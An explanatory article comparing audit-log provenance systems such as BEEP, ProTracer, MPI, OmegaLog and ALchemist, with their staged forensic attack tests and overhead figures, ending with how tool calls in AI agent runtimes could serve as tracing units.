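In a third staged attack, an employee used the text editor Vim to copy text from one of three secret files into a web page on the company's server, then downloaded the page from home. The ordinary graph showed all three files and 38 connections as possible parts of the leak. BEEP identified the correct file and connection. Timestamps would have pointed to the wrong file, because the employee opened all three before copying anything.

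Staged attacks tend to suit the system they demonstrate, so the most useful test is probably the one Lee and colleagues ran on 100 randomly chosen files from the 24-hour session. They traced each file backward with both logs. For 74 files, the ordinary graph was more than ten times as large as BEEP's.

| Test | Nodes, ordinary log | Nodes, BEEP | Edges, ordinary log | Edges, BEEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
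| Phishing email | 317 | 18 | 354 | 23 |
| Edited `.bash_history` | 860 | 5 | 2,135 | 4 |
| Text copied in Vim | 51 | 7 | 51 | 6 |
| 100 random files (average) | 485 | 36 | 786 | 67 |

Lee and colleagues report that BEEP's graphs were on average 40.93 times smaller for the three attacks, but only 13.5 times smaller for the random files. They don't explain the first figure, but it matches the drop in the total number of nodes across the three attack graphs, from 1,228 to 30. The `.bash_history` case accounts for 860 of the 1,228 nodes. Without it, the reduction is 14.7 times, close to the result for the random files. The slides for their conference talk list the three attacks separately and count nodes and edges together, with reductions of 16.3, 332 and 7.8 times. A typical reduction is therefore around a factor of ten, and the higher average comes mostly from one very favorable case.

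### How many of the remaining links are real

The Taser result shows that a graph's size doesn't indicate whether its links are correct. Five years after BEEP, *MCI* (Kwon, Wang and colleagues, 2018) measured BEEP's errors directly. The team, which included all three of BEEP's creators, recorded a week of activity and replayed it with altered inputs to identify real dependencies by seeing which outputs changed. For 100 randomly chosen files and connections, 12.8% of BEEP's results were false positives and 0.3% were false negatives.

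Most of the false positives examined in the BEEP paper came from objects that a unit had used but that had no effect on the output, because BEEP still applies the conservative rule within each unit. For example, Zipsplit, a program that packs files into several archives, first compresses all its input files into one temporary file and then divides that file up. BEEP linked every archive to every input, although the secret document in the test had gone into only two of the four archives.

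Links through memory can be wrong too. In another test, a user in Vim copied text from one file, replaced it in the clipboard with text from a second file, and pasted the second text into a third file. BEEP linked the third file to both of the others. Kwon and colleagues explain that BEEP checks only whether two units used the same memory address, not whether content passed between them.

The low rate of false negatives is encouraging, but this was a week of typical use, and an attacker may well do something unusual.

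### Overhead

BEEP slowed the nine programs in the speed test by less than 1.4%, and most by less than 1%. Lee and colleagues left out highly interactive programs such as Pine and bash because they couldn't run them from a script. The log grew by 12.28% on average. The increase was 0.6% for the download tool Wget but 37.1% for Firefox, where several threads may handle a single request and each adds its own markers. Over the 24-hour session, BEEP's entries took up 101 MB of a 700 MB log.

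These figures don't include the slowdown from the Linux audit system, which BEEP requires. *ProTracer* (2016), a later system that reuses BEEP's units, reports that this slowdown can reach 40%. BEEP itself therefore adds little by comparison, but a machine that had no auditing before would slow down by much more than 1.4%.

### Incomplete training

BEEP can log a workflow link only if that kind of link appeared in training. Lee and colleagues argue that this rarely causes trouble because the main workflow of a program hardly changes. Apache, for example, always passes a request from a listener to a worker, whatever the request contains.

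In an example from the BEEP paper, the listener stores a web address for each request, plus some extra fields if the connection is encrypted. If nobody used encryption during training, BEEP would miss the extra fields but still log one write and one read of the web address. That is enough to link the two units, because BEEP needs only one of the many instructions that write to the request's block and one of the many that read from it.

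To test the argument, Lee and colleagues trained BEEP on five programs with three sets of inputs each. The second set was a random 30–50% of the first, and the third was a similar share of the second. For Apache, they used three days of real web requests, then one day, then five hours. The share of Apache's instructions that ran during training fell from 48.2% to 20.7%, but BEEP found the same event loops with every set, as it did in the other four programs. It also found the same memory instructions in Apache and in the file-sharing program Transmission. The memory instructions it chose in Vim varied between sets, but they tracked the same objects and worked equally well in the cases they tried.

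This evidence is weaker than it looks, because only three programs tested that part of the method. The other two, w3m and Pine, have no workflow links through memory. The smaller training sets were also random samples of the same everyday use, so the experiment shows that BEEP needs few examples of common behavior but gives little evidence of how it handles behavior missing from training. Lee and colleagues accept that BEEP is unlikely to work for a workflow that training never covered, but argue that this is good enough for users who train it on their own normal activities.

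Ma, Zhai and colleagues later ran into this problem in *MPI* because they hadn't used Firefox's "Go back" button in training. Their trace of a malicious download broke off at a page where the user had often clicked links and gone back, and they had to add a training run that included the button. They also argue that loop passes are often too small to match what a user would call a task.

### Deep loops and programs without a usable loop

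If event loops are nested more than two levels deep, BEEP treats many jobs as one unit, which brings back some of the false dependencies. Lee and colleagues never saw loops nested more deeply than that, and a user can raise the two-level limit.

The opposite mistake is to split one job into two units. Lee and colleagues say this doesn't harm the graph, because BEEP will detect the link between the two halves and rejoin them. But BEEP can do this only if the link passes its workflow test. If the halves communicate through an object that every unit shares, BEEP will discard the link and miss the dependency.

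BEEP treats a program as a single unit if the program has no event loop, if nobody has trained BEEP on it, or if its makers have obfuscated the binary. In these cases BEEP falls back on the ordinary audit log and does not reduce the dependency explosion.

Programs written in languages such as Python may be harder to split. The binary that runs is the Python interpreter, whose main loop makes a pass for each small instruction of the program, so a pass doesn't correspond to a request or any other job. Some of the 94 programs in the survey were written in Python, but none of the 14 that Lee and colleagues instrumented were. Many agent runtimes, including Mini-SWE-Agent, are Python programs, so BEEP would need a way to find the programs' own loops inside the interpreter.

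## ProTracer: tracking sources per unit and logging only lasting changes

BEEP gives an investigator a much smaller graph but a larger log, because it still records every relevant system call and adds its own markers. Ma, Zhang and Xu published *ProTracer* in 2016, after Zhang and Xu had worked on BEEP. *ProTracer* keeps BEEP's units and addresses the log's size by changing what the log contains.

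ProTracer keeps a list in memory of the sources that may have influenced the current unit. This list is the unit's taint set, and each entry is a taint. When the unit reads a file or receives data from the network, ProTracer adds a taint for that source but logs nothing. When the unit does something with a lasting effect, such as writing a file, ProTracer logs the action together with the whole taint set.

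This saves space because ordinary logs are full of repetition. In an example from the slides for the *ProTracer* talk, Vim reads a large file piece by piece. An audit log records every read, but only the first one changes Vim's taint set. Other events have no lasting effect. If someone starts uploading a file to an FTP server and the connection drops before the server writes anything, ProTracer logs nothing.

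ProTracer assigns taints to whole units, files and connections, which avoids the overhead of following data through individual instructions. As in BEEP, the conservative rule applies inside a unit, so if a unit receives data from two connections and then writes a file, the log entry lists both connections.

### What happens at each event

| Event | Change to taint sets | Log entry |
|---|---|---|
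| Unit reads a file or connection | Unit's set gains the source's taint | None |
| Unit writes a file | None | The file, with the unit's set and the file's own taint |
| Unit sends data over the network | None | The connection, with the unit's set |
| Unit forks a child process | None | The child, with the parent unit's set |
| Unit writes to watched memory | Memory's set becomes a copy of the unit's set | None |
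| Unit reads watched memory | Unit's set gains everything in the memory's set | None |
| Process enters a new unit | Unit's set becomes the process alone | None |

"Watched memory" means the few memory locations that carry work between units, such as Apache's request queue. BEEP has already added markers to the program for these locations.

A write to a file keeps the file's earlier taint, which makes sense because the write may leave most of the old contents in place. A write to watched memory instead replaces the old taint set. Ma, Zhai and colleagues treat memory the same way in *Kernel-Supported Cost-Effective Audit Logging for Causality Tracking*, which describes a later system called KCAL. They explain that programs reuse memory, so a location that held a request derived from file A may later hold one derived from file C. If the two uses shared one history, the output of the second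 request would appear to depend on A as well.

### The reset at unit entry

The last rule in the table is the one that prevents dependency explosion. Suppose process *p* produces output *o* during unit *u*. The set that ProTracer logs with *o* is

T(*o*) = {*p*} ∪ I(*o*) ∪ M(*o*)

where I(*o*) contains the inputs that *u* itself received before *o*, and M(*o*) contains whatever *u* had picked up from watched memory by then. (For a file write, the entry also includes the file's own taint.) Without the reset, a set could only grow. T(*o*) would then include every input that the process had received before *o*, which is the set D(*o*) of the conservative rule.

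In the earlier example of 1,000 alternating reads and writes, the first log entry would list one input, the second two, and the last 1,000. The log would list all 500,500 pairs that the ordinary graph only implied. If each read and the write that follows it form a unit, the reset leaves one input per entry, or 1,000 in total.

The reset therefore affects the log's size as well as its accuracy. In *Dependence-Preserving Data Compaction for Scalable Forensic Analysis*, Hossain, Wang and colleagues point out that an ordinary log of *n* reads and *m* writes grows in proportion to *n* + *m*, while a log of writes with full taint sets can grow in proportion to *nm*. When they implemented ProTracer's rules without dividing programs into units, their logs became more than ten times larger, even though they skipped repeated writes whose taint set hadn't changed.

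But the reset discards information, which is safe only if ProTracer monitors every channel through which one unit can influence a later one. Files, pipes and connections are easy to monitor because programs use them through system calls. Memory is harder to monitor, and so is the model's context in an agent. Ma, Zhang and Xu argue that ProTracer finds every source of an output, but their argument depends on ProTracer capturing all the links through memory.

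Suppose one unit reads a file and keeps the text in memory, and the next unit writes that text to a second file. If ProTracer tracks both the memory write and the memory read, the first file's taint reaches the second unit. If it misses either one, the log entry for the second file omits the first. With BEEP's log, an investigator could ignore the unit markers and fall back on the conservative graph, which includes the original read. The dependency may be impossible to recover from ProTracer's log because ProTracer never recorded that read.

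The reset could also help an attacker. *SoK*, a survey of research on provenance and system auditing by Inam, Chen and colleagues, warns that a compromised program can misreport where its units begin and end. In ProTracer, a false marker for the start of a unit would clear the taint set, and the program's next output would appear to have no earlier cause.

### One time-stamped taint per file

When a unit reads a file, ProTracer adds a single taint to the unit's set instead of copying in the file's whole history. The taint consists of the file's name and a time. For example, ⟨`notes.txt`, 11⟩ stands for everything that had influenced `notes.txt` by time 11. To find those influences, an investigator looks up the preceding log entry for a write to `notes.txt`.

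Ma, Zhang and Xu give three reasons for this design. One is that a file may depend on hundreds of sources, and copying and merging sets that large at every read takes time and memory.

Time-stamped taints also let ProTracer handle events out of order. A small kernel module copies each event into a buffer, and several threads of a separate process work through the buffer in parallel. If program A writes a file and program B then reads it, one thread may reach B's read before another has dealt with A's write. With copied sets, the thread handling the read would have to wait, but with a time-stamped taint it can continue and leave the matching until someone runs a query. Watched memory can use copied sets because a single thread handles all of an application's events in order.

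The third reason is that copied sets would show that data from a website ended up in a file, but not which programs and files it passed through. ProTracer logs every lasting write with its own set, so a query can follow the chain one step at a time.

The published rules may have a gap. They assign a file's time stamp when a process opens the file. If another process changes the file before the first one reads it, the stamp is too early and the lookup would miss the change. The rule for pipes avoids this by creating a new stamp at every read.

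### Fifteen events and two log entries

Ma, Zhang and Xu illustrate the rules with a browser and a PDF reader. A user clicks a link to a PDF, and the browser's interface thread queues the address. A worker thread downloads the document, saves it in a temporary file, sends it to the reader through a channel between the two processes, and deletes the temporary file. The reader displays the document in one unit, and the user saves it in the next. In the table, *b* is the browser, *r* is the reader and *site* is the connection to the website.

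| Time | Event | Unit's taint set afterwards | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Browser enters a unit | {*b*} | |
| 2 | Browser writes to the queue | {*b*} | |
| 3 | Browser enters a unit | {*b*} | |
| 4 | Browser reads from the queue | {*b*} | |
| 5 | Browser opens the connection | {*b*} | |
| 6 | Browser receives the PDF | {*b*, *site*} | |
| 7 | Browser writes the temporary file | {*b*, *site*} | Adds entry: temporary file, {*b*, *site*} |
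| 8 | Browser sends the PDF to the reader | {*b*, *site*} | Adds entry: channel, {*b*, *site*} |
| 9 | Browser deletes the temporary file | {*b*, *site*} | Removes the entry from time 7 |
| 10 | Reader enters a unit | {*r*} | |
| 11 | Reader receives the PDF | {*r*, ⟨channel, 11⟩} | |
| 12 | Reader stores the PDF in memory | {*r*, ⟨channel, 11⟩} | |
| 13 | Reader enters a unit | {*r*} | |
| 14 | Reader fetches the PDF from memory | {*r*, ⟨channel, 11⟩} | |
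| 15 | Reader writes the saved file | {*r*, ⟨channel, 11⟩} | Adds entry: saved file, {*r*, ⟨channel, 11⟩} |

Only the entries from times 8 and 15 remain. A backward query from the saved file finds ⟨channel, 11⟩ in the file's set and looks for the last write to the channel before time 11. That write is the entry from time 8, which names the browser and the website.

The reset at time 13 clears the reader's set, and the memory read at time 14 restores only the sources that the saved file depends on. If the user had opened ten other PDFs earlier in the day, none would appear in the saved file's entry. This requires someone to have marked the reader's memory buffer as a link between units. Otherwise, the entry would contain only *r*, and the query would stop at the reader without reaching the website.

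ProTracer can delete the entry for the temporary file because it holds new entries in memory and writes them to disk only when the buffer is nearly full or the machine is fairly idle. It removes a file's entries only if the process that deletes the file also created it and no other process ever read it. Otherwise, it keeps the entries and also logs the deletion, since an attacker might delete a malicious library to hide an earlier stage of the attack.

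### Files that a program opens at start-up

The unit rules cover a program's event loop, but many programs open important files before the loop begins. Apache opens its access and error logs at start-up, then writes to them while serving requests. Most units share these files, so treating them like any other file would create false links between unrelated requests.

ProTracer therefore marks such files as global and doesn't log later operations on them. Ma, Zhang and Xu argue that this loses little, because a server's own log usually repeats part of what ProTracer already records. But if a separate program later reads the access log and acts on something an attacker put in a request, the graph will have no path from the request to that action.

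A program typically opens, reads and closes configuration files and libraries at start-up. ProTracer logs these events because a malicious library could enter the program this way, whereas BEEP ignores file accesses during start-up and shutdown.

### Log size

Ma, Zhang and Xu emulated five users for 24 hours each and ran ProTracer and BEEP side by side. One user ran a web server and an FTP server, one was new to Linux and tried out various programs, one studied for an exam, one wrote a report in Vim, and one mostly watched films and chatted. The researchers also extended the server and Vim emulations to three months.

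| Run | BEEP's log | ProTracer's log | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day, average of five users | 1.0 GB | 13 MB | 1.28% |
| Three months, server | 150 GB | 0.84 GB | 0.56% |
| Three months, client | 160 GB | 2.32 GB | 1.45% |

The 13 MB figure comes from the one-day runs. Over three months, the server averaged about 10 MB a day and the client about 27 MB.

The savings varied by program. ProTracer's log for the video player MPlayer was 0.01% of the size of BEEP's, compared with 6.62% for Firefox. A single web page may involve many servers, so Firefox produces many entries and fills the buffer quickly. ProTracer then has to write entries to disk before Firefox has deleted the temporary files they describe.

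LogGC, an earlier tool that removes useless events from BEEP's log after it is recorded, left logs about seven times larger than ProTracer's on average. Its log was smaller for the student preparing for an exam, at 1.4 MB compared with ProTracer's 2.2 MB, because LogGC has the whole log available when it identifies temporary files.

Inam and colleagues caution that most storage savings in this field are reported by the people who built each system, often using data that nobody else can use. This caution applies to ProTracer too, although its reported reduction of nearly 99% would still be large even if it were considerably overstated.

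### Running time

ProTracer slowed three server programs by less than 7% and five client programs by less than 3.5%. The slides for the *ProTracer* talk give average slowdowns of 4.0% for the servers and 1.9% for the clients, compared with 27.7% and 16.5% for the Linux Audit Framework. Much of the improvement comes from replacing that framework with a kernel module that only copies events into the buffer, so the monitored program doesn't wait while ProTracer works out the taint sets.

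Ma and colleagues found two years later, however, that ProTracer achieves its low overhead only if it has a processor core to itself. In a web-server benchmark, it kept that core about 95% busy, while KCAL, which drops redundant events inside the kernel, used 4% on average. The machines in the original tests had four cores, so ProTracer would have taken up about a quarter of their capacity. But KCAL slowed Firefox by about 15%, and its logs still contained 11% of the original events on average.

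### Five attacks

Ma, Zhang and Xu then staged five attacks, each in the middle of one to five hours of other activity. An attacker used a back door in an FTP server, an employee leaked company information through Vim, an administrator hid illegal files in another user's directory, a student changed exam scores with a stolen password, and a user fell for a phishing email. The table compares the graphs from forward queries.

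| Attack | All nodes, BEEP | All nodes, ProTracer | Files, BEEP | Files, ProTracer | Sources, either system | Processes, either system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing email | 864 | 305 | 12 | 12 | 5 | 8 |
| FTP back door | 580 | 128 | 37 | 66 | 33 | 23 |
| Changed exam scores | 432 | 226 | 67 | 85 | 2 | 2 |
| Illegal storage | 388 | 208 | 56 | 72 | 24 | 6 |
| Information theft | 148 | 82 | 21 | 36 | 1 | 4 |

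ProTracer and BEEP found the same number of sources and processes in every case, so ProTracer is no more precise than BEEP. Its precision comes from the units they share. The agreement is also weak evidence that the units are right, because ProTracer should reproduce any false dependency that BEEP's partition creates.

Tainting makes the graph smaller. Only 25 of the 864 nodes in BEEP's phishing graph are sources, processes or files. Most of the others appear to be units and the links between them, which an investigator rarely needs to see. When Firefox passes a download between threads, ProTracer carries the taint through the intermediate units without creating a node for each. Queries also took 3–11 seconds instead of 17–74.

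The higher file counts come from the libraries and other files that programs use during start-up and shutdown. These files make ProTracer's graphs more complete, as Ma, Zhang and Xu argue, but some may be false dependencies, since a program can load a library without using it.

### Programs without units and links that training misses

Like BEEP, ProTracer treats a program's whole run as one unit if training finds no event loop. The taint set then never resets while the program runs, so the dependency explosion returns. The taint sets in the log also grow, as in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. Malware usually ends up as a single unit too, but Ma, Zhang and Xu consider this acceptable because an investigator wants to see everything the malware did.

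A missed memory link has the opposite effect and breaks the causal path. ProTracer relies on BEEP's training runs to find these links, and Ma, Zhang and Xu agree with the BEEP team that training will rarely miss one. But Irshad, Ciocarlie and colleagues (2021) write in *TRACE* that training runs leave some dependencies undiscovered. Their system instead analyzes the program without running it to find data structures that several threads share, then marks the instructions that create dependencies through them. This should find links that training did not exercise, but it could also bring back false ones, because Apache's log buffer is also a shared structure.

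## Splitting by task instead of by loop pass

One pass of an event loop is often not a task, so better training would not solve every problem with these loops. In a program with a graphical interface, a pass may handle a single mouse movement. *MPI* (Multiple Perspective attack Investigation) therefore splits a process by tasks, such as browser tabs or downloads. Ma and colleagues published it in 2017, a year after three of them had built ProTracer, which relies on loop passes.

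In the paper's main example, a developer looks for a file-copying program. He uses Firefox for five minutes, opens 11 tabs showing seven websites, and downloads the program and some torrent files from a compromised forum. An investigator traces the program back to the search page, then traces forward to find anything else that came from that page. Making every loop pass a node gives a more precise graph, but one that is even harder to read. It has thousands of nodes, compared with more than 500 in the ordinary graph, because Firefox handles each scroll, click and mouse movement in a separate pass.

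Splitting by loop pass spreads a single download in the file-sharing program Transmission over thousands of units, because the program's loop waits one second, updates the status of the downloads and starts again. A pass may also make no system calls, leaving only markers in the log.

When a task is split into small units, many links are needed to connect its steps, and one missing link separates the earlier steps from the later ones. This happened when Ma and colleagues left Firefox's "Go back" button out of BEEP's training. If the whole tab were one unit, the steps before and after the click would both be in it.

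### Annotating the data structure behind a task

MPI relies on programs having a data structure for each task, such as a record for each open tab. Its design copies the way the Linux kernel switches between processes. The kernel has a record for each process, a number that identifies it, and a variable that points to the process now running. A developer marks the equivalent parts of a program's source code, using up to four kinds of annotation:

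- An *indicator* is a variable that changes when the program moves to another task. In Vim, it is `curbuf`, which points to the file the user is editing.
- An *identifier* distinguishes one task from another. For Vim, this is the file's full path.
- A *channel* is a variable that carries data between tasks, such as Vim's internal clipboard.
- A *delegator* is a piece of work that one thread hands to another, such as a request to download a page.

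MPI then finds the places in the source code that change an indicator, create a delegator or use a channel, and inserts code there. When the program runs, each thread records its current task. If a thread hands work to another, MPI stores the task's identifier with the delegator, and the receiving thread switches to that identifier when it starts the work. For example, Firefox may use separate threads to look up a website's address, download the page and decode its images. MPI assigns all of this work to the same tab, even if the threads work on another tab in between. BEEP would need a memory link for every handover.

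When a thread switches tasks, the inserted code updates the thread's note. It adds a marker to the log only at the next system call, and only if the task has changed since the last marker. During some searches, Vim switches to another file and back without making a system call, so MPI adds no marker.

A task can also stop and resume. In one example, a process reads `index.html` during task 7, switches to task 3 and reads `about.html`, then returns to task 7 and sends data over a network connection. Both parts of task 7 have the same identifier, so a backward query from the connection includes `index.html` but not `about.html`.

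### Window, tab or website

A developer can annotate several kinds of task in one program and let the investigator choose between them later. Firefox, for example, can be split by window, tab, website, page or page element. These units don't all fit inside each other, since one tab may show several websites and one website may be open in several tabs.

In the forum example, splitting Firefox by tab shows how the developer got from the search results to each download. Splitting it by website merges all the forum's tabs into one node, which makes it obvious that the malicious program and the torrent files came from the same website.

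The choice mattered even more when an administrator accidentally gave users of an FTP server access to classified files. BEEP made each command a unit, and its graph had 962 nodes. MPI's graph had 224 nodes when split by connection and 78 when split by user. Splitting by user also grouped each user's activity across network addresses. Ma and colleagues say that an investigator couldn't produce MPI's graphs from BEEP's log, because the log doesn't show which connection or user each command was for.

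Larger units have a cost, however, because MPI still applies the conservative rule inside each unit, as BEEP does. In the earlier example of *n* alternating reads and writes, if each unit covers *k* rounds and no data passes between units, the rule implies

(*n*/*k*) × *k*(*k* + 1)/2 = *n*(*k* + 1)/2

input-output pairs. For *n* = 1,000, units of ten rounds give 5,500 pairs, compared with 1,000 for units of one round. A tab that stays open all day can therefore collect false dependencies much as a process does, and splitting by page would then work better.

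### Annotation work and test results

Ma and colleagues needed only 36 annotations to split Firefox, which has about eight million lines of code, in three different ways. From these annotations, MPI identified 6,867 places to insert code. The nine other programs with reported figures needed four to eight annotations each. Fewer than 20% of the insertion points ran during the team's profiling runs, which suggests that a method based on training runs could miss many of them.

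MPI comes with a tool that suggests which structures to annotate. It compares a run containing one task with a run containing two, and looks for structures that appear twice as often in the second. To find Firefox's tab structure, Ma and colleagues repeated this with Google's home page, Google Drive and a local file, which ruled out structures that had more to do with the network or the disk than with tabs. They eventually chose 52 structures across 20 programs. The tool had ranked 42 of these first and the other ten second or third. Choosing the annotations still took them minutes to hours.

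MPI usually added less log data than BEEP, sometimes by a large factor. ProTracer's logs also shrank when it used MPI's units, because larger units let it discard more repeated events.

| Program | MPI's unit | Log growth, BEEP | Log growth, MPI | ProTracer log, BEEP's units | ProTracer log, MPI's units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | Tab | 42.16% | 18.20% | 593 MB | 229 MB |
| Transmission | Torrent file | 18.41% | 0.12% | 8.3 MB | 8.2 MB |
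| Apache | Connection | 15.38% | 5.37% | 22.1 MB | 20.1 MB |
| Vim | File | 2.23% | 0.13% | 17.2 MB | 9.5 MB |

MPI slowed most programs by less than 1%, and it was faster than BEEP in every test.

MPI had a smaller effect on the final graphs. In 13 attacks taken from earlier papers, it created on average a quarter as many units as BEEP or ProTracer, but its graphs had 92% as many nodes and 83% as many edges. Ma and colleagues explain that these attacks followed simple paths, for which BEEP's graphs were already small. The biggest reductions, such as the one for the FTP server, come from cases they designed themselves.

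In one of those cases, BEEP also missed a dependency. An employee of a games company opened an old version of a secret design in the drawing program TuxPaint, edited it, saved it under another name and emailed it out. BEEP's training hadn't covered some of the edits, so its graph of 1,832 nodes had no path from the design to the new file. MPI treated all the work on an image as one unit, so its graph of 152 nodes included the path.

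MPI's main limitation is that it needs source code and someone who understands it. *autoMPI* (Alhanahnah, Ma and colleagues, 2022) automates the search for indicators and identifiers in C and C++ programs. It compares runs on specially chosen inputs to find relevant functions, analyzes those functions for variables that could mark a task, and uses heuristics to shorten the list. It found every annotation site that the test programs needed, usually in about 16 seconds, but 27.5% of its suggestions were wrong. It also doesn't automate the annotations for work that passes between threads, which are essential for a program like Firefox.

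### Boundaries from a program's own log

Many organizations can't modify the programs they use, because they don't have the source code or the vendor supports only unmodified copies. But the programs may already mark their tasks. The web server nginx, for example, writes a line to its access log for each request.

In *OmegaLog*, Hassan, Noureddine and colleagues (2020) use such messages as boundaries. They examined 79 long-running programs and found that 64 log useful messages inside their event loops, though 17 of these do so only at the detailed debugging level.

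OmegaLog first analyzes a program's binary to find the statements that write log messages, the fixed text of each message, and the sequences in which the messages can appear. While the program runs, a kernel module adds a timestamp and the process and thread IDs to each message and copies it into the audit log. During an investigation, OmegaLog matches the messages to the possible sequences and ends a unit when a sequence ends.

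The database Redis logs one message just after it accepts a connection and another when the connection closes. If OmegaLog started a new unit at both messages, the system call that accepted the connection would end up in the wrong unit. OmegaLog therefore starts a new unit only at the closing message, because the loop makes no system calls after it.

Hassan and colleagues tested the analysis on 18 programs. It took between 12 seconds and just over an hour per program, and recovered more than 90% of the log messages in 14 of them. It recovered only 64% in PostgreSQL and 31% in Wget, mainly because these programs pass messages through a translation library that the analysis couldn't follow. OmegaLog slowed programs by 4% on average.

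Hassan and colleagues also staged three attacks. In one, an attacker used a malicious database query to steal an administrator's password from an online shop and then defaced the site. The ordinary graph showed thousands of possible causes. OmegaLog traced the query back through the database, the web server and the load balancer to the attacker's address, and its graph included the text of the query. They checked the graphs by hand but didn't measure error rates on a larger sample.

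OmegaLog works best with servers. Of the 17 graphical programs in the survey, 12 logged nothing useful for splitting them, and none of the four PDF readers logged opening a file. OmegaLog also can't separate tasks that a program handles asynchronously. The program starts one task before finishing another, so their system calls mix before either task logs its final message.

### Combining application and audit logs

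In 2021, Yu, Ma and colleagues, in *ALchemist*, tackled asynchronous programs by using the identifiers inside log messages as well as their order. Firefox's log, for example, records each switch between tabs and gives a number to each piece of background work, which it labels a transaction. ALchemist converts application logs and the audit log to a common format and combines them with 135 rules. Three ideas do most of the work:

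- An application entry and an audit entry match if they involve the same process, the same kind of action and the same file or network address at nearly the same time.
- Application entries with the same tab or transaction number belong to the same unit. If one transaction starts another, both belong to that unit.
- An audit entry with no match joins the unit of the audit entry before it.

Suppose a user opens CNN's home page in tab A, and the page requests a script. Before the script arrives, the user opens a news story in tab B, so Firefox's network thread serves both tabs in turn. The script then runs in the background and reads `secret.txt`. The transaction that downloaded the script started another to store it, which started another to run it, so an investigator can follow the chain from the file read back to tab A. An investigator going by time alone would blame tab B.

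For the email program Thunderbird, each log contains information the other lacks. Thunderbird keeps all messages in one file, so you can't tell from the audit log which email the user opened, but the application log contains the message's identifier. If the user then clicks a link in the email, only the audit log records that Thunderbird started Firefox.

Yu and colleagues tested whether ALchemist assigned events to the right units. They first ran several tasks separately to see which events each one produced, then ran them all at once. With ten websites open in Firefox, 99.7% of ALchemist's assignments were correct, and it made 96.8% of the assignments it should have made. For eight of the other 13 programs, both figures were 100%.

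A second test covered eight machines over seven days, with 14 staged attacks among ordinary activity. ALchemist identified all the units involved in the attacks and no others. On average, 92.8% of the audit events in its graphs belonged there, and the graphs contained 99.6% of the events they should have. Some errors came from the rule that assigns an unmatched event to the preceding unit. ALchemist slowed programs by 1.1% and required 6.8% more storage.

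In the same test, OmegaLog could handle only eight of the attacks, and 90.7% of the audit events in its graphs were correct. ALchemist averaged 95.3% on those eight. Yu and colleagues couldn't obtain OmegaLog's code and wrote their own version, so the comparison may not be entirely fair to OmegaLog.

ALchemist needs a parser for each log format, though Yu and colleagues found that formats rarely change. It also depends on the logs being trustworthy, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might arrange activity so that its rules produce wrong results.

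For graphical programs, the user interface is another source of information. *UIScope* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) analyzes interface events, which reflect what the user was doing, together with system events, which give the details. It doesn't require changes to the program and could help when a program's logs are too sparse for OmegaLog, but Yu and colleagues list it as unsuitable for servers.

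### Recognizing a task by its system calls

MCI, the system by Kwon and colleagues, needs only the ordinary audit log and copies of the programs. An expert can apply it after an attack if audit logging was on.

The expert runs each program on typical jobs with a tool called LDX, which changes an input and checks which outputs change. LDX can therefore detect control dependencies as well as copied data. MCI turns the results into causal models, which are patterns of system calls and the dependencies between them. It then searches the audit log for these patterns.

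MCI solves the Vim clipboard case that BEEP got wrong. The user copied text from two files but pasted only the text from the second. Vim's system calls for the first file match a pattern for opening and copying, while those for the second match a pattern that also includes pasting, so MCI links only the second file to the result.

A pattern can be ambiguous if, like a network read followed by a file write, it could match many pairs of events in a busy log. MCI narrows down the possibilities by using files and connections that appear more than once. Kwon and colleagues report no errors for most programs, and at worst 8.3% false positives and 5.2% false negatives.

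The expert's jobs must cover what the program later does, which is a form of BEEP's training problem. Hassan and colleagues add that MCI may work poorly when several programs run at once and their events arrive in an unexpected order. An agent runtime would probably be especially difficult for MCI, because the model chooses each step and two similar jobs may produce different sequences of system calls.

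### Units across several machines

Some systems use units to limit false dependencies across a whole network. TRACE, by Irshad and colleagues, splits programs on each host into units and joins the resulting graphs into one for the organization. An investigator can then follow an attack from one machine to another without including everything a long-running program did on either.

HADES, by Liu and colleagues, uses a much larger unit, the logon session. Windows creates one when a user logs on and associates the user's processes with it. HADES traces an attack from a session on one machine to the session it opened on another, which avoids linking all the activity on both machines. This separates users well, but it would not divide the work of an agent that stays logged on for days.

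### What passes between tasks

All these methods need a way to mark or infer where each task begins and ends, and a record of what passes between tasks. If a developer forgets to annotate Vim's clipboard, for example, MPI will lose the link between copied text and the file it came from. OmegaLog derives dependencies only from the audit log, so it would miss data that one request leaves in memory for another. An agent runtime's record of tool calls could supply the markers, but the model's context carries information from one call to the next without any file or network connection between the tools.

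## Which system events belong to a tool call

A tool call is an obvious candidate for a unit because the runtime already records where it begins and ends. Gruber and Hilgert found two entries for every call in the transcripts of the OpenClaw assistant. The request entry contains the tool's name, its arguments and an identifier. The result entry repeats the identifier and adds the output, an error flag and a timestamp. For shell commands, it may also include the duration and exit code. Separate log files record the start and end of each call with the same identifier, but OpenClaw deletes them after 24 hours.

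BEEP needed training runs and a rewritten binary to find boundaries like these. For an agent, an investigator can read them from a file. But the fields that Gruber and Hilgert list don't include the ID of the process that ran the command, or the files it opened. The kernel's log has that information but no call identifiers, so someone has to work out which system events belong to which call.

Each step of the earlier seven-step session would become a unit. The page, `config.yaml` and `client.py` would then be in three different units, so the graph also needs links between calls. For example, *Agent-Sentry* (2026) adds an edge when an argument of one call came from another call.

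### Why loop passes don't work here

BEEP's own units would work badly for an agent. The coding agents that Barbaste and colleagues studied mostly run on asynchronous loops, and so does OpenClaw's gateway. Suppose the gateway is waiting for a model's reply in one conversation while it runs tests in another. One pass of its event loop may receive part of the reply, the next a few lines of test output, and the third a new Telegram message. The reply and the test run would each be spread over many passes, as downloads were in Transmission, and the tracer would need a memory link each time it joined one pass to another.

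The runtime's record avoids this as long as the runtime logs the start of each call before the tool does anything. If it saved only finished calls, a crash partway through one could leave a changed file with no record of the call that changed it. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that saves each intended external action before carrying it out. If the runtime crashes before it receives the result, it marks the outcome as unknown.

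### How much happens in one call

*AgentLens* (Hong, 2026) ran ten agent frameworks on the same 11 coding tasks and counted how often each loaded a program with `execve`.

| Framework | Median program loads per tool call |
|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 117.2 |
| SWE-agent | 51.6 |
| SmoLAgents | 15.2 |
| AutoGen | 10.7 |
| CAMEL | 3.0 |

The tasks were the same, so the differences come largely from how each framework carries out a call. These figures include only program loads, and each program may open many files, so each call must produce more system events than the figures show.

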